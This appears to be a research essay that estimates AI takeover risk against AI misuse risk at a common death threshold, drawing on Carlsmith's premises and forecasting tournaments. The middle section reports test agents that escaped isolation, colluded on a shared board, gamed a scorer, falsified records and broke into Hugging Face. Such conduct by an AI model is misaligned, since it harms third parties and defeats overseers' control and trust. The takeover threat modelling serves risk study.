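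Rival AIs could also make an early attempt more or less likely. An AI that expected a competitor to overtake it would have a lower q, and so more reason to hurry. But its competitors might help defend against it, which would lower p0. It could also join forces with them, although Carlsmith notes that an AI would probably gain less from a takeover if it had to share power with others that had different values. If it shared power equally with three others, success would be worth only a quarter as much to it, so an AI with an 8% chance on its own would benefit from joining only if the group had a better than 32% chance. Coalitions of AIs with different aims might therefore make fewer hopeless attempts than AIs acting alone, although an AI with no chance on its own might accept much worse odds.

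All of this assumes that the AI estimates its chances accurately. If many AIs are planning a takeover, the first to act may be the one that has most overestimated its chances. Suppose a takeover requires ten years of preparation, and a thousand AIs independently estimate the time they need. If their estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years, the lowest would typically be about three and a half years, so the first attempt would come far too early. With only ten AIs, the lowest estimate would typically be about seven years.

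The assumption that the estimates are independent is a big one. Copies of one model would probably make many of the same mistakes, and models from different companies might too, since they learn from similar data. So a thousand copies could all be overconfident or all too cautious. Progress in AI might also be so fast that a later, more accurate system is ready to act before an early, overconfident one has finished preparing.

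A further objection is that an AI with a real chance of disempowering humanity would have to be good at planning, and so would probably judge its own prospects well. That is plausible for its understanding of the outside world, but it is less clear that the AI would reason as well about its own future aims, which developers might never have trained it to think about. Weaker AIs are more likely to be overconfident, but they are also less able to kill a million people, so many rash attempts might fail too early to become mass-casualty events.

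### What AI agents did in 2026

The nearest evidence from real systems comes from tests in 2026 during which AI agents broke rules and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' computers. The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had given them.

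OpenAI let outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated ended up sharing a message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

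The agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Within hours they discovered how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they obtained the flags, and they hoped data held by Hugging Face would help them get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

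This was a serious unauthorised attack, but nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents took any action to help AIs take control of the world. They were trying to pass a test. To fool the scorer, many of them looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, but according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

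The breach is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI that did want to take over would be patient. Such an AI would have good reason to avoid an attack that drew attention to it, since being noticed could ruin a later attempt, but an agent that cares only about its test score has no such reason to wait. The incident fits Christiano's view that AIs would do alarming things for many different reasons better than it fits the view that the first visible sign of trouble would be a failed bid for power.

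The transcripts contain some small gambles that resemble the choice about waiting. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest of the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and sometimes pressed agents that thought they were already disqualified, telling them they had nothing to lose. Another agent planned to try an extra trick when it submitted its answer, but dropped the idea after judging that the trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. The calculation would predict this behavior, but there are only a handful of cases, and only test scores were at stake. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they warn that those agents often made mistakes.

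The incident is more worrying as evidence about whether other AIs would resist a rogue one. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same internal model, so models with different aims might be less likely to join in. But if a developer relied on copies of one model to monitor each other, they could all cooperate in an attack instead.

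Other agents besides OpenAI's have also caused concern. Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its own models on July 30, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity testing. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, so unauthorised cooperation between agents is not limited to one company's models.

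None of this evidence shows how likely an AI is to attempt a takeover that it would probably lose. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because that question was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. To estimate the probability, researchers would need to know a misaligned AI's long-term goals, how it valued the alternatives to takeover, and how long it expected its goals to survive. They can learn very little about any of these from an agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score.

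## How are both chains cut at the same number of deaths?

Nobody knows how often AIs would attempt takeovers they were likely to lose, but an analyst can still work out how much such attempts would change the comparison with misuse. To do this, the analyst truncates both chains, ending each one at an outcome of at least D deaths instead of at its usual, later outcome.

### Adding failed attempts to the takeover chain

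Four probabilities describe the takeover chain at this endpoint:

- a is the chance that misaligned AIs attempt a takeover during the period.
- s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- m_s is the chance that a successful takeover kills at least D people.
- m_f is the chance that an unsuccessful attempt kills at least D people.

Partial successes count as unsuccessful here, because an AI that keeps control of only one country has not taken over the world. An analyst who expected many partial successes could give them a separate branch.

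An attempt can reach D deaths in two ways. It can succeed and kill enough people, which has a probability of a × s × m_s, or it can fail and kill enough people, which has a probability of a × (1 − s) × m_f. One attempt can't do both, so the two probabilities add up:

**Risk of at least D deaths = a × [s × m_s + (1 − s) × m_f]**

The plain takeover risk is a × s. Moving the endpoint from takeover to D deaths adds the deadly failures and removes the takeovers that kill fewer than D people. The truncated risk is therefore higher than the plain one only if

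**(1 − s) × m_f > s × (1 − m_s)**

In words, deadly failures have to be more likely than takeovers that kill fewer than D people. The chance of an attempt, a, appears on neither side, so it doesn't affect which risk is larger, only how large both are.

This condition is easier to meet when most attempts fail. If 70% of successful takeovers would kill at least D people, the failures have to be at least this deadly:

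| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Truncation raises the risk if m_f is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 77% or more | Impossible |

Truncation should therefore lower the estimate if Soares is right that an AI able to do enormous damage could nearly always take over, but raise it if attempts are hurried and unlikely to succeed, as long as a few per cent of the failures are deadly.

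m_f has to be an average over failures, and the AIs that fail most often are probably the least able to kill. Suppose half of all attempts come from weak AIs that always fail and kill D people 2% of the time. The other half come from strong AIs that succeed 40% of the time and kill D people in 23% of their failures. The weak AIs account for five of every eight failures, so m_f is about 10%, lower than the 12.5% midpoint of the two rates.

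### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. D is one million deaths and the period is ten years. There is a 10% chance of a takeover attempt, and an attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, so the plain takeover risk is 2%. A successful attempt has a 70% chance of killing at least a million people, and a failed attempt has a 10% chance.

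Deadly takeovers then have a probability of 10% × 20% × 70%, or 1.4%. Deadly failures have a probability of 10% × 80% × 10%, or 0.8%. The total is 2.2%, slightly above the risk of takeover regardless of deaths, but more than a third of this total now comes from attempts that humans defeat.

For misuse, suppose there is a 20% chance that a group with useful help from AI sets out to kill on this scale. It then has a 25% chance of obtaining a weapon and using it, and the attack has a 30% chance of killing at least a million people. Multiplying these gives 1.5%. If 1% of such attacks go on to cause an existential catastrophe, the risk of existential catastrophe from misuse is 0.015%.

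| Endpoints | Takeover chain | Misuse chain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched (takeover against a million deaths) | 2% | 1.5% | 1.3 |
| Both at a million deaths | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Both at existential catastrophe | 2% | 0.015% | 133 |

The last row treats every takeover as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives that step a probability of 95%, which would reduce the ratio to about 127. The row also leaves out failed attempts that cause an existential catastrophe in some other way, for example by setting off a nuclear war. If 1% of the deadly failures did so, they would add only 0.008 percentage points.

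Here the mismatched comparison comes close to the matched one, but only because truncation adds about as much takeover risk as it removes. If 40% rather than 10% of failed attempts killed a million people, the truncated takeover risk would be 4.6%, about three times the misuse risk. Failed attempts would make up 70% of it, and the plain takeover risk would still be 2%. If only 1% of failed attempts were that deadly, the truncated takeover risk would be just under 1.5%, and the misuse risk would be very slightly larger.

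The result also depends on how the analyst draws the misuse chain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the levels of danger at which AI companies promise extra safeguards, distinguishes steps that must all succeed from alternative routes through a single step. A hacker might get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and needs only one to work. Suppose the group in the example had two independent routes to a usable weapon, each with a 25% chance of working. Its chance of getting through that step would be 1 − (0.75 × 0.75), or about 44%, and the misuse risk would be 2.6%. Misuse would then outrank takeover, even though nothing about the AIs had changed.

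### What else has to match?

The two chains can be directly compared only if they share a time horizon, an endpoint and the events they take as given, as well as the same D. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the first three as conditions for directly combining estimates.

The length of the period makes a large difference, since a steady risk of 0.15% a year comes to about 1.5% over ten years and about 7% over 50. The analyst also needs a rule for deaths that occur after the period ends, because an engineered pandemic released in the last month would kill most of its victims later. One reasonable rule is to count events that begin within the period and all the deaths they cause in the following five years.

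D should apply to a single event in both chains. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts the property damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues' model of cyber risk starts from a rough estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. That total is 500 times the legal threshold, but every incident in it could be too small to reach the threshold. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

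Like Murray and colleagues, they combine attempts, success rates and damage into an expected harm per year. This is useful for setting safety thresholds, but it doesn't give the chance of reaching D. An expected toll of 100 deaths a year could mean a hundred attacks that kill one person each, or a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million. Only the second would add to a mass-casualty estimate with D set at one million.

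#### Background risk and safeguards

The misuse estimate should cover only the risk that AI adds to the baseline. In the model that Anterola and colleagues use, AI may add harm through more attempts, a higher success rate or more harm per success. If 0.5 of the 1.5 percentage points in the worked example would exist without AI, AI adds only 1 point, and the takeover-to-misuse ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.2. AI companies treat this baseline inconsistently. In the safety frameworks that Anterola and colleagues compare, Google DeepMind measures added cyber risk against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI specifies no comparison.

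Both estimates should also assume the same safeguards. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to consider one future in which organisations and governments carried on as they were, and another in which they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The average estimated chance of catastrophe was nine percentage points lower in the second future for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight points lower for misalignment. Comparing a misuse estimate from one future with a takeover estimate from the other would therefore partly measure the effect of the safeguards.

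#### Events with mixed causes

Some events could fit either chain, such as a person deliberately releasing a rogue AI or an AI recruiting people to help it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the future will very likely involve a mix of misuse and misalignment. Saeri and colleagues' categories also overlap. In their example, an AI that helps make a bioweapon could plausibly count as either "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities".

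A workable rule is to classify each event by whose plan led to the deaths. If a person orders an AI to seize power and it obeys, the event belongs in the misuse chain. If a person frees an AI that then pursues its own aims, the event belongs in the takeover chain, even though a human made it possible. An event also belongs in the takeover chain if the AI pays people to run errands they don't understand, because the AI is carrying out its own plan.

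This still leaves cases in which an AI and a group of people knowingly help each other for different reasons. The analyst can put these in a shared category. Suppose the 2.2% and 1.5% in the worked example share 0.3 percentage points. The combined risk is then 3.4%, not 3.7%. The takeover-to-misuse ratio is 1.8 if all the shared events are counted as takeover and 1.3 if they are all counted as misuse, so it makes sense to report both.

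Misuse of an AGI also depends on alignment, as *Misalignment or misuse?* argues, so an analyst might estimate misuse risk by assuming that AI follows orders. The analyst then has to multiply that estimate by the chance that AI does follow orders before comparing it with an overall takeover risk. If that chance were 60%, a misuse risk of 1.5% would fall to 0.9%. The adjustment matters less for weaker systems, because someone who needs only a few technical answers doesn't need an AI that will faithfully carry out a long plan.

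#### Repeated attempts

The formula so far covers one attempt, but another could follow a failure. Suppose a series of attempts has a 10% chance of beginning, every attempt has the same odds as in the worked example, and the series stops if one succeeds.

| Maximum number of attempts | Chance of a takeover | Chance of an event with at least a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
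| 5 | 6.7% | 6.3% |

Deadly failures make the mass-casualty risk larger at first. In a long series of attempts, though, one will probably succeed, and some series end in a takeover without any attempt killing a million people. The table assumes that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt, which is doubtful if the failure killed a million people.

For repeated misuse, the expected number of successes differs from the chance of at least one. Ten independent attacks that each have a 20% chance of success produce two successes on average, but there is an 11% chance that all ten fail.

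### How the ranking changes as D rises

The choice of D can determine which danger looks bigger. The next table repeats the worked example's invented figures for a million deaths and adds invented figures for other values of D. The chances of a takeover attempt, of its success, and of a group using a weapon are the same for every value of D.

| D | m_s | m_f | Chance that a misuse attack kills D | Takeover chain | Misuse chain | Ratio |
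|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 3.2% | 4% | 0.8 |
| 1 million | 70% | 10% | 30% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 100 million | 60% | 2% | 4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 7 |
| 1 billion | 55% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.025% | 46 |

In this example, misuse is the larger risk when D is 10,000 deaths, but takeover is far larger when D is a billion. This is because most of the successful takeovers kill a very large share of humanity, so raising D to a billion excludes few of them but nearly all the misuse attacks and failed takeovers. Failed takeovers make up half the takeover chain's risk at 10,000 deaths and about 4% at a billion, so they matter most to people worried about disasters at the lower end of the scale.

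The ranking doesn't have to move in this direction. Suppose the main misuse danger is an engineered virus that either fizzles out or spreads around the world. Almost every attack that kills a million people might then kill 100 million. If the chance of reaching 100 million deaths were 28% instead of 4%, the misuse risk at that level would be 1.4%, and the two dangers would be about equal.

There is little evidence on how quickly real estimates fall as D rises. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, much lower than those in their own study. But the gap reflects not only the threshold, because different people made those forecasts and the experts in the Saeri study could also count financial and political catastrophes in which nobody died.

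### How many people would a successful takeover kill?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of the people alive at the time would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

He considers three causes of death. The first is the takeover itself, since killing people might help the AIs win or stay in power. The second is industrial expansion afterwards, on such a scale that humans can no longer live on Earth, perhaps because the oceans boil. The third is an AI that actively wants people dead, which he thinks is unlikely.

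Much of his estimate depends on how hard the AIs would try to protect people from industrial expansion. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to spare humans might be enough. He puts the chance of such a wish at perhaps 85%, with around a 20% chance that it would be too weak to help. After some other adjustments, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction. A reader who replied to the notes accepts the logic but puts the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. On that view, nearly every takeover would be a mass-casualty event.

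The formula needs m_s, the chance that a takeover kills at least D people, whereas Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of humanity killed. With that average, m_s would be 100% if every takeover killed exactly half of humanity, but 50% if half of all takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody. When D is one million, m_s can hardly be lower than 50%, because takeovers that kill fewer than a million people add almost nothing to the average. Greenblatt's estimate therefore puts m_s between about 50% and 100%, a range that includes the 70% in the worked example.

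A commenter on the online post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a figure closer to the form the formula requires, putting the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. The chance of at least a million deaths can't be lower than the chance of billions. Both figures are personal guesses rather than results from a testable model, so their rough agreement is weak support.

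The timing of the deaths also matters. The Redwood Research notes count an extinction if a takeover causes it within 300 years, and deaths from industrial expansion might come long after the takeover. An analyst might count only deaths from the takeover itself, to match a single attack in the misuse chain. Greenblatt guesses that these deaths would average about 25% of people, excluding cases in which industrial expansion wipes out humanity, so m_s could be as low as 25%. That would reduce the truncated takeover risk in the worked example to 1.3%, below the 1.5% for misuse.

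He also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people when they take over, because they would be less sure of winning if they didn't. If he is right, s and m_s are not independent. An analyst who assigns a lower chance of success because the AIs are weak should also consider assigning a higher death toll to successful attempts.

The notes are much less help with m_f because they give no probability. According to them, failed attempts could kill many people, and this is more likely if there are many rogue AIs, since one of them might benefit from something like a pandemic. In the worked example, takeover outranks misuse at a million deaths only if m_f is above 1.25%, so even a rough published estimate would be valuable.

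### What about permanence?

Counting deaths leaves out permanence, which is a large part of why people fear takeover. In the worked example, truncation discards the 0.6% chance of a takeover that kills fewer than a million people, even though humanity would permanently lose control of its future in all of those cases. The mass-casualty endpoint also gives a failed attempt that kills a million people the same weight as a takeover that kills everyone.

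For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that deaths alone cannot measure how severe an existential catastrophe is. Greenblatt takes a similar view of his own estimates. He doubts that the difference between a takeover that kills 25% of people and one that kills 90% should much affect anyone's actions, because humans would be disempowered in either case and the future would probably be much worse.

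How much this undermines truncation depends on how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a disaster from which humanity recovers. A reader can apply their own weight for existential catastrophe to the worked example, treating every takeover as existential and giving each recoverable event with a million deaths a weight of 1.

| Weight of an existential catastrophe | Takeover-to-misuse ratio | Failed attempts' share of the takeover total |
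|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 29% |
| 10 | 13 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 121 | 0.04% |

Someone who thinks losing humanity's future is a thousand times worse than a recoverable disaster would give little weight to the direct harm from failed takeover attempts. Those attempts could still matter to them if they changed the chance of a later takeover.

People disagree widely about this weight, which is a good reason to report the risk at both endpoints. Doing so takes little extra work, since the truncated formula already requires a and s. The relevant figure also depends on the decision. A health ministry deciding how much protective equipment to stockpile needs to know the chance of a million deaths, whether or not the AI that caused them would go on to take over. A funder mainly concerned with the long-term future needs the existential figure.

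The other way to restore permanence is to leave the takeover chain unchanged and extend the misuse chain to existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for this multiplies the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that an existential outcome follows, then adds the chance of existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as civilisation-wide, but the same formula works for an event that kills D people.

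The first part requires an estimate of the chance that a mass killing leads to permanent ruin, which the worked example sets at 1%. If it were 10%, the takeover-to-misuse ratio at the existential endpoint would fall from 133 to 13, and if it were 0.1%, the ratio would rise to more than 1,300. Evidence on this step is very hard to find. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society that has not recovered by a certain date might still recover later, so a long collapse doesn't prove a permanent one. Cutting both chains at D deaths avoids having to estimate this chance.

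The second part is easy to forget because most misuse chains are about weapons. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes people who use AGI to take control of humanity covertly or to manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. A permanent dictatorship of this kind could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. If its probability in the worked example were 0.5%, the risk of existential misuse would be 0.515% instead of 0.015%, and takeover would be about four times as likely as existential misuse instead of 133 times.

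## What do published estimates look like at a common endpoint?

An analyst can cut published estimates short in the same way as the invented ones in the worked example. Carlsmith and most reviewers of his report gave a probability for each of his six premises. Multiplying a person's first four probabilities gives the chance that misaligned AIs seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Multiplying that result by one minus the fifth probability gives the chance that they do this damage but don't disempower practically everyone.

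Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The first four multiply to 13.5%, the chance of a huge disaster. He gives such a disaster a 60% chance of stopping short of human disempowerment, so the chance of a huge disaster that humanity survives is 8.1%. All six multiply to 5.1%, his well-known estimate of about 5% for existential catastrophe. By his numbers, a huge disaster that humanity survives is more likely than an existential catastrophe.

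### The reviewers' estimates

The same arithmetic works for seven of his reviewers: the forecasters Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Christian Tarsney, and the researchers Neel Nanda, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel.

| | Great damage (premises 1–4) | Great damage that stops short of disempowerment | Existential catastrophe (all six premises) |
|---|---|---|---|
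| Kokotajlo | 46.8% | 2.3% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 39.5% | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Levinstein | 25.4% | 12.7% | 11.4% |
| Nanda | 14.3% | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| Carlsmith | 13.5% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| Tarsney | 8.8% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's estimates differ by a factor of nine for the chance of great damage and about 84 for the chance of existential catastrophe. The ninefold gap combines a threefold difference on premise 1, whether the relevant AI systems will be possible by 2070, with another threefold difference on the next three premises together. They disagree most on premise 5, where Kokotajlo gives a 95% chance that great damage grows into the disempowerment of humanity and Aschenbrenner gives 20%.

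Aschenbrenner expects people to correct misaligned systems fairly easily, using cybersecurity, control over computing power and other AIs. His exceptions are a sudden jump in AI abilities or a deception that many systems keep up together. Kokotajlo doubts that civilisation would respond adequately. Their estimates for premise 6 also differ by about a factor of two, because Aschenbrenner thinks AIs that escaped correction would probably be only subtly misaligned and might even have better values than humans.

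The estimates in the middle column don't consistently rise with overall pessimism. Aschenbrenner is far less worried than Kokotajlo overall, yet he gives nearly twice the chance of a survivable disaster. A high estimate requires believing both that great damage is likely and that humans can stop it from spreading. Levinstein comes closest to this, with a 25.4% chance of great damage and even odds that humans stop it from spreading.

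Two other reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer, each put the chance of a survivable disaster below 1%, mainly because they thought great damage was unlikely and would usually lead to permanent disempowerment if it happened. Thorstad put it below 0.005%. He thought permanent disempowerment was extremely unlikely even after great damage, so moving the endpoint raises his estimate about 200-fold. The estimate is still low partly because he gave premise 3 only a 0.1% chance. Soares merged several premises and a second anonymous reviewer left one blank, so their estimates don't fit the table.

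In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment also put the premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting mostly short-range political and economic events. Twenty of them gave usable answers to all six premises in September 2022. Multiplying each person's answers separately gives a median chance of about 2.7% for great damage, about 2.5% for damage that stops short of disempowerment, and about 0.14% for existential catastrophe. The typical superforecaster therefore thinks that if AI does great damage, it will very probably stop short of disempowering humanity.

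Multiplying the group's median answers instead gives an 8.6% chance of great damage, which is three times too high for the median forecaster, because different forecasters doubted different premises. After the forecasters discussed the questions and updated their answers in May 2023, their median for premise 5 was 5%. Kokotajlo's figure is 95%. These two views imply opposite things about failed attempts, even if both sides expect the same amount of damage.

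### How much do the multiplied figures tell us?

Carlsmith's premise 4 counts combined damage in dollars rather than deaths from a single attempt, so the 8.1% from his numbers does not estimate the chance of a deadly failed takeover attempt. If one in five of the survivable disasters included a takeover attempt, and one in four of those attempts killed a million people, the chance of a deadly failed attempt would be 0.4%. Both fractions are invented, and there is no published estimate of either.

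Premise 5 must come true by 2070, so an AI that did great damage in 2068 and took over in 2075 would count as stopping short of takeover. The middle column also includes cases in which humans end up sharing power with an AI they cannot remove.

These are also old judgements. Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10% by May 2022, but the premises he changed can't be inferred from the new total alone. If he became more pessimistic only about premise 5, a total of 10% would imply about a 3% chance of a survivable disaster, less than half his earlier estimate. If he changed only the first four premises, it would imply about 16%, almost double his earlier estimate.

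Premise 1 has probably aged worst, because AI has advanced so quickly since the reviewers answered. Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner look quite different in the table, but they gave identical answers to premises 2, 3 and 4. Their overall estimates of the chance of great damage therefore differ only because they disagreed about timing in premise 1. If the relevant systems do become possible, both put the chance of great damage at 20.8%, and the chance of great damage that stops short of takeover is 12.5% for Carlsmith and 16.6% for Aschenbrenner. Kokotajlo's figures are 60.8% and 3.0%.

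#### The bias of multi-step estimates

Kokotajlo and Soares both worry that using so many premises lowers the total probability, a bias that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Lifland adds that asking how a catastrophe would happen encourages people to picture one dangerous system, while safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys one. He thinks people would give higher probabilities of disaster if they started by considering how hard that is to achieve.

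Carlsmith replied that a broader focus on good outcomes would raise many questions outside his report, such as how people might misuse aligned AI. He also pointed out that an argument with very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, which suggests that the choice of inputs matters at least as much as the number of steps.

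Some people's direct estimates are much higher than the product of their answers about the individual premises. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 43.5%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. Lifland, for instance, gave 30% for the six premises together and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. But the superforecaster's nearly fortyfold gap suggests that they didn't treat the premises as parts of one calculation.

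The bias affects some endpoints more than others. If each of Carlsmith's probabilities were too low by a twentieth of its value, correcting them would raise the chance of great damage by 22%, from 13.5% to 16.4%. The chance of existential catastrophe would rise by 34%, from 5.1% to 6.9%, because it depends on two more premises. The chance of a survivable disaster would rise by only about 18%, because a higher figure for premise 5 means that a smaller share of disasters is survivable. Comparisons at the earlier endpoint are therefore somewhat less exposed to this bias, although someone who badly underestimates premise 5 will overestimate how many disasters humanity survives.

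### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A more direct approach is to ask the same people about both endpoints. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. They estimated the chance that a given cause would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years ("catastrophe") and the chance that it would reduce the population below 5,000 ("extinction").

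Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100:

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe risk divided by extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |
| Engineered pathogens (superforecasters) | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |

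Superforecasters estimate that AI is 2.7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, and 38 times as likely to cause extinction. Comparing the 0.38% chance of extinction from AI with the 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens would wrongly make pathogens seem about twice as dangerous. Even at a common endpoint, the ranking of AI and nuclear weapons depends on which endpoint is used, because superforecasters consider nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill 10% of humanity but much less likely to cause extinction.

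In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a post on his blog, Scott Alexander suggests that AI may have received the highest extinction risk because, unlike a virus, it can deliberately hunt down survivors such as an isolated tribe. Several teams in the tournament doubted that an AI would bother, since people in remote places would pose little threat to it, but that argument concerns the AI's goals rather than its abilities.

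The two forecasts for pathogens are weaker evidence than those for AI. The Institute worried that open discussion of pathogens could spread dangerous information, so it asked about them in a separate survey, without the months of debate that the other questions received. The pathogen forecasts also don't measure the misuse chain, because they include the risk that would exist without AI.

#### Why the AI figures mix different dangers

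The organisers asked whether AI would cause the deaths but didn't specify whose plan it would be carrying out. Participants imagined very different events. Some described an AI that attacks people to prevent them from shutting it down, which could be a takeover attempt. Others discussed armed forces that trust AI too much and accidentally start a nuclear war, or rival AIs that fight over resources and kill the humans in the way. Deliberate misuse could count too, and an AI that released an engineered virus might belong under both headings.

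Subtracting the estimates for extinction from those for AI disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity leaves 1.75 percentage points for superforecasters and nine for AI experts. This difference covers more than failed and partial takeovers. It includes wars that AI sets off by accident, and takeovers that people survive without regaining control, such as one that leaves two billion alive. Greenblatt's guess that half of humanity would die in an average takeover, with only a 25% chance of extinction, implies that many successful takeovers would be included.

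The tournament's threshold is also much higher than a million deaths. It is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, so a failed attempt that killed 50 million would not count. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's figure of roughly 14% for the first four premises alongside the tournament's 2.13% and 12%, among other forecasts of catastrophe. At $12 million a death, Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage corresponds to about 83,000 deaths, so the tournament's threshold is nearly 10,000 times as high.

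Forecasters may give answers of about 2% to many alarming and unfamiliar questions without adjusting much for the size of the event, which is another reason for caution about fine differences between thresholds. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance to AI killing 800 million people, while Good Judgment's gave a median of about 2.7% to the far smaller disaster in premise 4. The tournament covered 30 more years and more kinds of AI disaster, which may partly explain why the two estimates are so close.

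#### Which forecasters to believe

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), AI experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters' estimate, and their estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Although the paper was published in 2025, participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

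Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower risk estimates, especially for extinction. The top fifth of AI experts put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts, and the risk of extinction at 0.24%, about a twelfth of the figure for all AI experts. This group was only five people, and Hadshar warns that there is little evidence that skill at this task carries over to accuracy about the distant future. Superforecasters may also have predicted others' answers well simply because many of them knew one another.

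The experts may not represent their field either. Effective altruism takes AI risk unusually seriously, and 42% of the experts had attended its meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The tournament also isn't an independent check on Carlsmith's estimate. Participants have since said that the background material mentioned it, and that some people built their forecasts by assigning their own probabilities to his premises.

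### Newer forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, also forecasts the two endpoints separately. Hadshar cites its forecasts of about a 4% chance by 2100 that an AI failure reduces the human population by more than 10%, and a 1.9% chance of extinction from AI. These forecasts imply that nearly half of such catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with less than a fifth for the tournament's superforecasters. However, the forecasts date from around the time of the tournament, and an AI "failure" could be either an accident or a bid for power.

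The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The sceptics thought demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI would be among the most informative things they could learn. A failed takeover attempt would be such a demonstration, but these figures don't give its probability.

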